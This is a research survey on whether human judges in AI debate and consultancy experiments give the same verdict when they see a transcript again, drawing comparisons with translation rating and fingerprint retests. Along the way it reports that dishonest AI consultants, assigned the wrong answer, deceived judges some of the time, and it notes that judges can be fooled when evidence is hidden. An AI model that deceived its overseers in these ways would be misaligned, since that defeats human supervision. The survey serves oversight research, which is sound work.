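# Test-retest consistency of human judges in AI debate and consultancy experiments

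## What it means for a judge to agree with themselves

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on questions they could not judge unaided. In two of its protocols, debate and consultancy, a human judge reads an exchange of arguments and then gives a verdict. Experimenters usually ask how often that verdict is right. Researchers in several areas of medicine also ask whether a rater would give the same answer if shown the same case again.

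*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which system won. Because one system's win is the other's loss, training rewards each for exposing the other's falsehoods. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

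In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may ask questions. A coin toss beforehand decides whether the adviser must defend the right answer or the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They intended it as a worst-case version of the common practice of training language models on human ratings. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both protocols in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges in place of the people the protocols are meant to help.

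Michael and colleagues used human debaters in place of AI systems for part of their experiment, and they published a debate and a consultancy on the same question. They picked the transcripts by hand as illustrations, so the pair doesn't show how often such things happen. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a science fiction spy story that the judge could not read, sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

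The debate judge started at even odds. Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents had been caught with a cache of small arms and blamed a Russian for framing them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, at the sale, that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, wrongly complaining that A's evidence had not mentioned arms. A protested, and on the next turn the judge conceded the point ("not sure where I was mentally last week") and moved to 60% for A. A then showed that the framing came later in the story than the sale, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

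In the consultancy, the adviser had to defend B. The judge stayed at even odds for most of the eleven speeches, then voted for B with 60% confidence, remarking that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

Suppose each judge gets the finished transcript again a month later. The debate judge ended almost certain, but would have chosen B if they had voted during the absent-minded week, even though the text already contained the missing words. The consultancy judge hardly had a view to repeat. No published debate experiment appears to have measured how often such judges would change their verdicts, and Michael and colleagues took care that nobody judged the same story twice.

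### Consistency and accuracy

Retest agreement is the share of items on which the same judge gives the same verdict on two occasions. The flip rate is one minus that share. Between-judge agreement is the share of items on which two different judges give the same verdict, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. A systematic error is a wrong verdict that the judge would tend to repeat. Much of the relevant measurement comes from people who study text labelling, and they call retest agreement "intra-annotator" and between-judge agreement "inter-annotator".

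A judge can answer consistently and still be wrong every time. For example, a judge who always believes a character's stated motive will read the line about disturbances near the United States in the Pashkov question, vote B, and vote B again a month later. On a set of questions about characters who lie about their motives, this judge would have 100% retest agreement and 0% accuracy.

If one judge always believes a stated motive and another never does, each agrees with themselves every time, but the two never agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) takes high retest agreement combined with low between-judge agreement as a sign that the labels reflect stable differences of perspective. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), which describes one annotator's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, cautions that stable work by one person over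 time does not establish that a second person would have made the same choices.

The reverse pattern, in which judges agree with each other but not with their earlier selves, is rarer. Abercrombie and colleagues expect few such cases, apart from systematic errors and population-wide shifts in values. An example would be a panel whose members all vote B in May and all vote A in July.

Accuracy and retest agreement constrain each other only loosely. Judges in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran were right 84% of the time. A judge with that accuracy on each of two passes through the same transcripts might get the same ones wrong both times, for a retest agreement of 100%, or an entirely different set wrong the second time, for 68%. Flips do limit accuracy, because when there are two answers and one is right, every flip means that exactly one of the two verdicts was wrong. A judge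 who flips on 20% of transcripts therefore cannot average better than 90% across both passes.

The errors that Michael and colleagues catalogued illustrate the practical difference. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition. A verdict could fall into more than one category. An inattentive judge may well catch the argument on a second reading, but a false intuition will probably remain. This is a guess based on the category names, and only a second reading could test it.

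Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart, on four tasks such as spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably low, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They also tried to check their interpretation of the agreement patterns by asking two experts to mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' marks did not explain the agreement rates, and on most tasks the experts agreed poorly with each other. When people label an item consistently but disagree with one another about it, I would therefore treat a difference of perspective as a hypothesis about that item.

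### A verdict as a probability

The simplest model treats a verdict as a chance event. On a given transcript, a given judge chooses answer A with probability p, and a second reading is an independent draw with the same p. The two readings agree if both come out A, which has probability p × p, or both come out B, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p):

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.9, the chance of agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so a judge who picks one answer nine times in ten still changes their verdict on nearly a fifth of such transcripts. The chance of agreement is 90.5% at p = 0.95 and 58% at p = 0.7, which is not much better than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

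A judge's p is different from the confidence the judge states. The consultancy judge put 60% on B. If that judge arrived at exactly 60% on every reading, the vote would go to B every time and retest agreement would be perfect. Agreement falls only if the stated confidence varies enough between readings to cross 50%. If it is normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of ten points, it favors B about 84% of the time, and retest agreement is about 73%.

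The same arithmetic applies to two judges. If one chooses A with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The average of their two retest agreements is higher by (p₁ − p₂)². For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, the judges agree with themselves 67% of the time on average and with each other 58% of the time, a gap of 0.3², or 9 percentage points. Judges rarely agree with each other more than with themselves because this gap can't be negative. Under this model, p would have to change between the two occasions.

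Some disagreement between judges also comes from each judge's own inconsistency. Two judges who both have p = 0.8 will disagree on 32% of such transcripts even though their leanings are identical. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a similar pattern. When raters repeated the task after five months, their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, while the correlation between different raters across the dataset was 0.673. This suggests that even identical raters would have differed somewhat.

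### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters a judge, since coin tosses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say that a judge reads 100 transcripts twice, splits the verdicts evenly between A and B on both passes, and gives the same verdict on 80:

| | Second reading: A | Second reading: B |
|---|---|---|
| First reading: A | 40 | 10 |
| First reading: B | 10 | 40 |

Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance. The formula, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives it, is

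kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is 0.8 and pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The judge's agreement with themselves is therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

If all the transcripts were equally hard, with half leaning towards A and half towards B, we can use the model to work out what sort of judge would produce that table. Let p now be the probability that the judge gives their usual verdict on a transcript. Setting p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8 gives p ≈ 0.887, so the judge gives the other verdict about 11% of the time.

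Transcripts are unlikely to be equally hard, though. A judge who always gives the same verdict on 60 of 100 transcripts and tosses a coin on the other 40 would also agree with themselves on 80 transcripts on average across two readings. If half of the coin tosses count as going against the judge's usual verdict, 20% of all verdicts do. That rate is 11% when all transcripts are equally hard, and every other mixture that yields 80% agreement falls between the two. A third reading does not help to tell the mixtures apart, because the expected share of transcripts with three matching verdicts is 70% whether the transcripts are equally hard or split 60/40. With four readings, the expected share with matching verdicts is 62% if they are equally hard and 65% if they split 60/40.

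Kappa depends on the cases as well as on the judge. Uebersax's *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* models the probability of a diagnosis as rising with the severity of the case, and shows that the shape of the curve greatly affects kappa. In an extreme case, every transcript in a set leads the judge to pick A with probability 0.887. The judge agrees with themselves 80% of the time, but kappa is zero because two independent coins with the same bias would agree just as often.

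Kappa also depends on how the verdicts are coded. The verdicts of the judge in the table give a kappa of 0.6 when they are recorded as A or B. If the judge is right 84% of the time on each pass, recording the same verdicts as right or wrong makes the chance agreement 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, and lowers kappa to about 0.26. Anyone reporting kappa for a debate judge would also need to report the raw agreement and the coding.

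Kappa can be calculated without an answer key, so it can be used where accuracy has no clear meaning. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels, although the expert had invented the labelling scheme, and between 0.47 and 0.73 for the positions of the segment boundaries. One reader of three myths is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that a debate judge might pick out the same passages as important on both readings and still draw different conclusions from them.

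### What the model leaves out

Independence is the model's most doubtful assumption. A judge who remembers the first verdict can repeat it without weighing the arguments again, and retest agreement then overstates how stable the judgement is.

Learning changes p. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after each debate so that they would improve, and a judge who has improved should disagree with some earlier verdicts. If p for the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95 between readings, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, and many of the changed verdicts are corrections. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that each annotator gave to the same texts before and after the main labelling task, so a difference between the two sets may come from practice, noise or both.

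Judges also change their minds for good reasons, and debate depends on this. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Bali sounds better until one system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and better again once the other mentions the expedited passport service. A judge who changes their mind at each step is responding to new information. These changes don't count as flips, because a retest compares two verdicts on the whole transcript.

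A judge who rereads an unchanged text can find a good reason to change their verdict. If the debate judge in the Pashkov case had voted for B in the week of the missed quotation and noticed the small arms a month later, the new verdict would have been both a flip and a correction. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues) separates labels that differ for valid reasons from labels that are errors. Researchers can't make that distinction from verdicts alone, so a retest would also have to collect the judge's reasons.

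## Human debate and consultancy experiments

Most of the evidence on how people judge debates and consultancies comes from four experiments from 2023 to 2026. All four measured accuracy and confidence, but none reports a second verdict from the same judge on an unchanged transcript, and the designs of three ruled one out. The designers had good reason to avoid repeat verdicts, because they wanted to measure how often judges get the right answer from the arguments, and a judge who sees the same question again also draws on what they learned the first time.

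### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues collected their data at New York University between February and August 2023. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. They were about science fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters in length and that only the debaters could read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge commented between rounds, stated a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. The scoring rule rewarded judges for putting a high probability on the right answer and subtracted a small penalty for every extra round.

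Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 arguing instead, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The GPT-4 results are now of historical interest, because that model often repeated quotations it had already given and was bad at lying. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time when they were human and 13% of the time when they were GPT-4.

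The judges' accuracy varied a lot. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that spread must be luck, because the 19 judges shared 154 debates, or about eight each. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates judges' skill from chance. Converted from log-odds into percentages, its estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in about 79% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above in about 90%. For human consultancy, the same calculation gives 60% and 86%.

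No one judged the same story twice, according to the appendix on robustness checks. The researchers did hold more than one debate on some questions, originally to measure how much the outcome varies when the question stays the same. That analysis covers 155 debates on about 107 questions. The variance of correctness was 0.15 within questions, compared with 0.13 across all human debates. It would have been lower within questions if the question largely determined whether the judge was right, because repeated debates on one question would then tend to end alike.

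Two debates on the same question have a 30% chance of ending with one right verdict and one wrong one, calculated by doubling the variance within questions. This is the closest equivalent to a repeated measurement in the 2023 data, though not a close one, because the two debates had different judges and different transcripts. The 30% therefore combines each judge's own inconsistency with differences between judges and between debates.

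After each debate, judges also filled in a form about how sound their reasoning had been, given the information they had at the time. By then they knew the right answer, so their replies can't be used as a second verdict.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but AI systems did all the arguing. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, with a second model picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Exchanges ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. These debaters are also long out of date, but the study remains one of the largest of its kind, with over a thousand hours of judging.

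Khan and colleagues drew up separate, smaller question sets, totalling 200 questions, for the human part of the study because a story could appear only once in it. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a test phase. They chose those who agreed with other judges and explained their verdicts well, to avoid selecting people by their score against the answer key.

That filter probably also affects consistency. A judge who guesses agrees with any other judge only half the time, so selecting for agreement will tend to remove erratic judges. It will also remove steady judges with unusual views. The 21 who remained are therefore likely to be more consistent than the 30 who applied, and a retest of such a panel would be weak evidence about unscreened judges.

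### Confidence and calibration

A judge is calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that the answers they give 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that judges' confidence in their final verdicts differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they put at least 95% on an answer in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

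Khan and colleagues found that their judges were, if anything, underconfident in debates. Judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancy, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Discarding the least confident verdicts raised accuracy, and debate remained more accurate than consultancy at every cut-off.

These results show that confidence is useful for deciding which verdicts to trust, but a well-calibrated judge can still be inconsistent. Suppose a judge notices the decisive quotation on half of their readings. They are certain of the right answer when they notice it, and otherwise report 50% confidence and guess. This judge is perfectly calibrated and right 75% of the time, but two independent readings of the same transcript would produce the same verdict only 62.5% of the time.

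Low confidence might still help predict which verdicts would flip on a retest, since a judge at 55% needs a smaller change to cross 50% than a judge at 95%, but nobody can check this with the published data.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates about science fiction stories had almost no prior views, and in 91% of the debates the judge began within five points of even odds. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues sought judges who did have prior views. From 650 candidates they chose 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim about COVID-19 as true or false, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, and experts had checked the labels of the 121 claims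 against scientific papers.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Judges with sceptical views improved under both protocols, and the gap between protocols was not statistically significant for this group. Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

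Participants completed an average of 8.8 sessions in debate and 6.6 in consultancy, and the analysis accounts for the tendency of one person's verdicts to resemble each other. Statisticians call such data "repeated measures" because each person is measured more than once, but a retest would require the same judge to assess the same item again. The main text does not describe any repeated sessions, and it does not say whether a judge could see the same claim under both protocols. Even if a judge did, the second session would be a new conversation, because judges question the advisers live and no two sessions have the same transcript.

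Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did the most to rule out repetition. They analysed responses from 507 people recruited online, each of whom took part in a single debate or consultancy. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One item asks whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence, read a three-round debate, and chose again.

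The best-known result is a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests) among 92 of the 507 participants. The rest were in other conditions. Among the 80 participants in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

There are two reasons to treat the 16-point gain with some caution. With 92 people, 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The group's initial accuracy was also unusually low, compared with 50% to 52% in the other four conditions. If some of the 92 were guessing and guessed unluckily, their accuracy would have improved when they were asked again, even without a debate. A control group that answered twice with nothing in between would have shown how much of the gain to expect from asking again.

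Two more groups in the same paper partly make up for the small sample of 92. They read a debate under the same procedure before discussing it. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a smaller gain than in the original group but a more reliable estimate because the sample is larger.

In one condition, two to four participants then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the other, a single participant exchanged messages with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy changed little, going from 63.0% to 62.2% among the people who talked to each other and from 54.3% to 57.1% among those who talked to the AI systems. Confidence rose by about five points in both conditions.

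Carro and colleagues also formed panels after judges had answered individually, sorting those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. These are the highest figures in the study, but individual judges in the same three conditions were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading, so the debate itself probably accounts for most of the rise. Each judge read the debate only once, so the votes do not show which judges would have voted the same way again. How much a majority vote reduces the effect of judges' inconsistency depends on how correlated their errors are.

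### Two answers from the same judge

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both collected two or more answers to the same question from each judge. Both report how many judges changed their minds, which is not the same as a flip rate. In the COVID-19 study, judges changed their answer in 24% to 28% of debates and 35% to 38% of consultancies, depending on their prior views.

A retest gives judges the same information both times, whereas a debate deliberately adds information between their two answers. A judge who knows nothing about a topic might guess between two possible answers, then read a debate that leads them to the right one every time. They would be perfectly consistent in judging the transcript, yet they would change their answer in half of all cases because half of their guesses were wrong. A judge who learned nothing from the debate and guessed again would also change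 their answer in half of all cases, so the change rate can't distinguish an ideal judge from a useless one.

The direction of the changes carries more information. If a judge has the same probability of choosing the right answer on two occasions, moves from right to wrong are as likely as moves from wrong to right. Converted from percentages into people, the changes that Carro and colleagues report look like this:

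| What came between the two answers | Judges | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 4 | 19 |
| A consultancy | 80 | 18 | 16 |
| Discussion among people, after a debate | 127 | 7 | 6 |
| Discussion with two AI systems, after a debate | 105 | 6 | 9 |

The answer changes in the debate row are too lopsided for noise alone to explain. In the consultancy row, 34 of 80 people changed their answer, with almost no net effect. Noise would produce this balance, but so would persuasion in both directions, since consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

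The two discussion rows come closest to a retest in the human debate literature. Judges who had already read the whole debate gave a verdict, then gave another a short time later. About 10% of verdicts changed after judges talked to other people, and about 14% after they talked to the AI systems. Judges heard new arguments between the two verdicts, which raises these figures, but they also surely remembered their earlier answers, which lowers them. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so neither percentage can serve as an estimate of the flip rate or as a limit on it. If some participants had answered a third time without any discussion, the study would have included a short-interval retest with almost no extra effort.

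In 225 consultancies in the COVID-19 study, the adviser happened to argue for the answer that the judge already favoured. Judges still switched answers in about 31 of these (14%), although they heard no adviser argue for the other side. Some of those judges may have been erratic. Others probably had sound reasons, because they knew that the adviser might be lying, and a weak argument for one's own view is a reason to doubt it. Switching was more common when the shared view was wrong (19%) than when it was right (10%), as one would expect if some judges recognised that the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer.

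### Swapped speakers

Experimenters often reverse the order of the two debaters so that neither side benefits from speaking first. Carro and colleagues prepared each of their debates in both orders and showed every participant one version. This balances any advantage from speaking order across the group, but it does not show whether any individual would have voted differently on the other version.

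Even if vote totals are the same for both speaking orders, we cannot tell from them how many judges would reverse their verdict if the order were swapped. Suppose 60% of the people who read a debate with A first vote for A, and so do 60% of those who read it with B first. These totals would arise if 60% of people would choose A in either order and 40% would choose B. They would also arise if 20% always chose A, 40% always chose whoever spoke first and 40% always chose whoever spoke last, in which case 80% of judges would reverse their verdict if they saw the swapped version.

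Khan and colleagues showed both orders of each debate to the same judge only when the judge was an AI system. They did this to cancel out strong biases they had found in AI judges. An equivalent experiment with people would have to account for judges remembering the first showing, and none of the four studies attempted one.

In its 2025 call for research in cognitive science, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, states that it knows of no prior work with human subjects on small perturbations in oversight protocols. These are slight changes to what the judge sees or does, such as a new speaker order or different wording. The statement does not mention plain retests, in which nothing changes, but the results of a perturbation are hard to interpret without one. If 15% of judges reverse their verdict when the speaker order changes, the new order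 accounts only for the excess over the percentage who would have reversed it anyway. The experiment by Carro and colleagues appeared after the call and does not fill the gap that the institute describes.

### What accuracy alone implies

There was no retest, but published accuracy figures set some limits on how consistent the judges can have been. The figures below were calculated for this report from the four papers' results and do not appear in any of the papers.

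In the earlier model of independent readings, let p now be a judge's probability of giving the right verdict on a transcript. The average of p over all judges and transcripts is the accuracy, a. The average retest agreement then works out as

retest agreement = a² + (1 − a)² + 2 × (variance of p)

If every judge has the same p on every transcript, the variance is zero and agreement is at its minimum, a² + (1 − a)². If every error is systematic, p is always 0 or 1 and agreement is 100%. With an accuracy of 84%, retest agreement is therefore between 73% and 100%. Without the assumption of independence, the minimum falls to 68%, the figure given earlier.

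| Study | Debate: accuracy | Debate: lowest agreement | Consultancy: accuracy | Consultancy: lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | 84% | 73% | 74% | 62% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 58% | 60% | 52% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 51% | 49% | 50% |

The upper limit is 100% in every row, so the ranges overlap almost entirely. The higher accuracy of debate judges in 2023 therefore doesn't show that they were more consistent than consultancy judges. If dishonest consultants fooled people by hiding the same evidence every time, consultancy judges could be wrong in a quarter of cases and never change a verdict. For the COVID-19 claims and the scientific topics, the lower limit is so close to the 50% expected from coin tosses that we can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy.

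Sampling error also makes the floor uncertain. Michael and colleagues observed 84% accuracy in 154 debates, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 78% to 90% and therefore a floor of about 66% to 82%.

Accounting for differences in skill between judges hardly narrows the range of possible retest agreement. The estimated spread in skill between judges of human debates is about 5.5 percentage points, and adding it to the formula raises the floor by only 0.6 points. The differences that matter are between transcripts. If half of the errors behind the 84% accuracy figure were systematic, and the other half were lapses spread evenly over the remaining transcripts, retest agreement would be about 85%. Whether half is a reasonable guess cannot be judged from the published data.

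The calculation also works in reverse. If judges agree with themselves at a rate r, the highest accuracy they can have is

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For 80% retest agreement, this caps accuracy at about 89%, slightly below the 90% cap obtained by counting flips without assuming independence. For 70% agreement, the cap is 82%. If a retest of the 2023 judges showed 70% agreement, it would therefore be hard to reconcile with their 84% accuracy, unless the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the judges had changed between readings. If a protocol requires judges to be right 95% of the time, they must repeat their verdicts at least 90.5% of the time, however good the debaters are.

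## Planned re-rating of translations and forensic evidence

Researchers in machine translation and fingerprint examination have had people judge the same items again and recorded whether their answers changed. Translation quality is partly a matter of taste, so the translation retests are only loosely comparable to a retest of debate judges. The fingerprint retests are a closer match because examiners weigh evidence on a question that has a right answer.

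### Ranking translations

The organisers of WMT, an annual workshop (now a conference) that compares machine translation systems, rely on human raters to decide which systems are best, and they began retesting those raters early on. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) describes an evaluation in which each rater judged 10% of the items twice. Another 40% came from a common pool, so that different raters would judge the same items. The organisers had just dropped fluency and adequacy scores, which took 26 seconds per sentence and on which two raters agreed less than 40% of the time. They kept a simpler task, in which raters ranked several translations of one sentence from best to worst.

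By 2015 the raters were all researchers, mostly from teams that had entered systems. Each saw a source sentence, a human translation and up to five machine translations in random order, and could rank machine translations as equal. The organisers then split every ranking into pairs, so that five translations gave ten comparisons, each with the result "better", "worse" or "equal". Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, give these average kappas across language pairs:

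| Year and raters | Same rater twice | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| 2012 | 0.407 | 0.330 |
| 2013, researchers | 0.560 | 0.403 |
| 2013, crowd workers | 0.464 | 0.251 |
| 2014, researchers | 0.522 | 0.367 |
| 2015, researchers | 0.595 | 0.405 |

If the three results were about equally common, the 2015 kappas imply that raters agreed with their own earlier comparisons about 73% of the time and with other raters about 60% of the time. Some of the changes raters made to their own comparisons were small, since a move from "better" to "equal" counts as a full disagreement.

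Some language pairs changed much more than the averages. For translation from German into English, within-rater kappa rose from 0.344 in 2014 to 0.801 in 2015. Bojar and colleagues attribute the general rise in 2015 to merging near-identical translations, so that raters no longer had to choose between texts that differed only in details such as punctuation. That probably helped, but within-rater kappa fell that year for French and Russian, both into and out of English. Small numbers of repeated comparisons may explain some of these changes.

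Merging near-identical translations matters for debate because it changed the items but not the raters' task. If removing close calls makes raters more consistent, the same judges will have a lower flip rate on debates with clear winners than on evenly matched ones.

Much of the disagreement between raters seems to come from inconsistency within each rater. One minus kappa measures disagreement relative to chance. For 2015 it is 0.405 within raters and 0.595 between them, so raters disagreed with themselves about 68% as much as with each other. The ratio is between 69% and 89% in the other rows of the table, and 77% for the crowdworkers that Abercrombie and colleagues retested. If debate judges followed the same pattern and two judges disagreed on 30% of transcripts, each would change their verdict on roughly 20% to 27% when judging them again. This is a rough guess based on other tasks,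 but it can be made without a retest. Carro and colleagues had groups of three read the same debate, and those groups could supply the between-judge figure.

Both researchers and paid crowd workers took part in the 2013 evaluation. Researchers' kappa was higher by 0.15 for agreement with each other and by 0.10 for agreement with themselves. The first gap may be larger because researchers share standards that crowd workers lack, while lapses of attention affect both groups. For translation from Russian into English, however, crowd workers repeated their own comparisons more reliably than researchers did.

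All of these repeats fell within a single evaluation campaign. In 2015 the average account spent less than six hours on the task, so a rater might well have remembered an earlier ranking, which would raise agreement. But the calculation matches pairs of translations, and a rater may have seen the same pair alongside different translations the second time, which would lower agreement.

### Scores from 0 to 100

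WMT stopped ranking translations in 2017 and asked raters to score each one from 0 to 100. On this scale, a rater who gives a translation 71 and later 74 has hardly changed their mind, but the two scores don't match. To calculate kappa, someone must first decide how close two scores must be to count as the same.

How close two scores must be to count as matching largely determines the measured agreement. In *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) counted two scores as matching if they were within a chosen number of points. For whole documents in the 2020 evaluation, kappa between different raters was about 0.12 with a tolerance of 5 points and about 0.64 with a tolerance of 30. Their correction for chance assumes that random scores would spread evenly from 1 to 100. If real scores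 cluster, which is likely when most translations are decent, more matches happen by chance than the formula allows for.

Grundkiewicz and colleagues had nearly 27,000 document scores from two years of evaluations, but they did not calculate within-rater agreement for documents because very few raters had scored the same document twice. That figure would have been the most useful one to compare with debate, because a translated news article is closer in length to a debate transcript than a single sentence is. Researchers evidently have to plan repeat ratings, even in large evaluations.

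### Marking errors in translations

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) planned such repeats for two rating methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained specialists mark each error in a translation and classify it by type and severity. A formula then subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which the paper proposes, drops the error types. Raters mark errors as major or minor and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves.

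Kocmi and colleagues had raters annotate English texts translated into German by 12 systems and one human. Ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM, while eight bilingual raters and a separate group of ten translators used ESA. Two months after the first round, the researchers asked the same raters to annotate the same documents again in the same order.

| | ESA: same raters | ESA: different raters | MQM: same raters | MQM: different raters |
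|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.482 | 0.189 | 0.281 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.149 | 0.254 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Marked some error in the same segment | 69.6% | 66.6% | 61.9% | 40.1% |
| The same, minor errors only | 70.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 44.4% |
| The same, major errors only | 82.6% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 62.9% |

A Pearson correlation of 0.403 means that a rater's first score accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the second. For MQM the share is under 4%, partly because of the scoring formula. The average segment lost only 1.2 points, so overlooking one major error on the second pass changed the score by about four times the average penalty.

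Kocmi and colleagues conclude that raters are more consistent when they use ESA, and most of the within-rater figures support this. But the Kendall correlation is higher for MQM (0.207) than for ESA (0.149), although the paper's text describes ESA as higher on every measure. Because this discrepancy is unexplained, ESA's advantage in repeatability looks probable but not established.

In three of the four pairs of correlations, raters agreed with other people more than with themselves. This can happen even though, as shown earlier, two judges' average retest agreement can't be lower than their agreement with each other, because a careless judge may agree more with a careful judge than with their own second attempt. For correlations, if one group's scores correlate with their own repeats at r₁ and another group's at r₂, and their errors are independent, the correlation between the groups can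 be as high as √(r₁r₂).

With r₁ at 0.189 for MQM, a correlation of 0.281 between groups requires r₂ to be at least 0.42. The second group may well have been that consistent, since it consisted of WMT's own specialists, who marked 3.37 errors per segment compared with 0.53 in the retested group. The same explanation would work for ESA if only one of its two groups took the retest and the other had a retest correlation of at least 0.58. A debate experiment that retested only its weaker judges could also find a higher correlation between groups than between test and retest.

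Raters were least consistent about individual errors. When they repeated the task, only 29.3% of the errors they marked overlapped by even one character with an error they had marked before. The share fell to 16.9% if the severity also had to match, and to 8.4% if the detailed error type had to match too. (The table's caption attributes these figures to ESA, but the text describes MQM, and only MQM has error types.) Between different raters, 50.2% of errors overlapped. Kocmi and colleagues say this share was higher because the WMT specialists had marked so many errors that an overlap was more likely.

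A rater could flag the same segment twice for different reasons. Similarly, a debate judge might choose answer A on both readings but rely on different quotations, so a repeated verdict doesn't mean the judge reasoned the same way twice.

Kocmi and colleagues also planted translations in which random words replaced part of the text. ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, and MQM raters did in 78%. This tests whether raters notice a meaningful difference, which is easier than giving an unchanged text the same score twice.

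### Fingerprint examiners

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print taken from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints without being told that they had judged them before. The researchers knew the right answer for every pair and had chosen difficult pairs. They found the non-matching ones by searching a database of 580 million fingers for close lookalikes.

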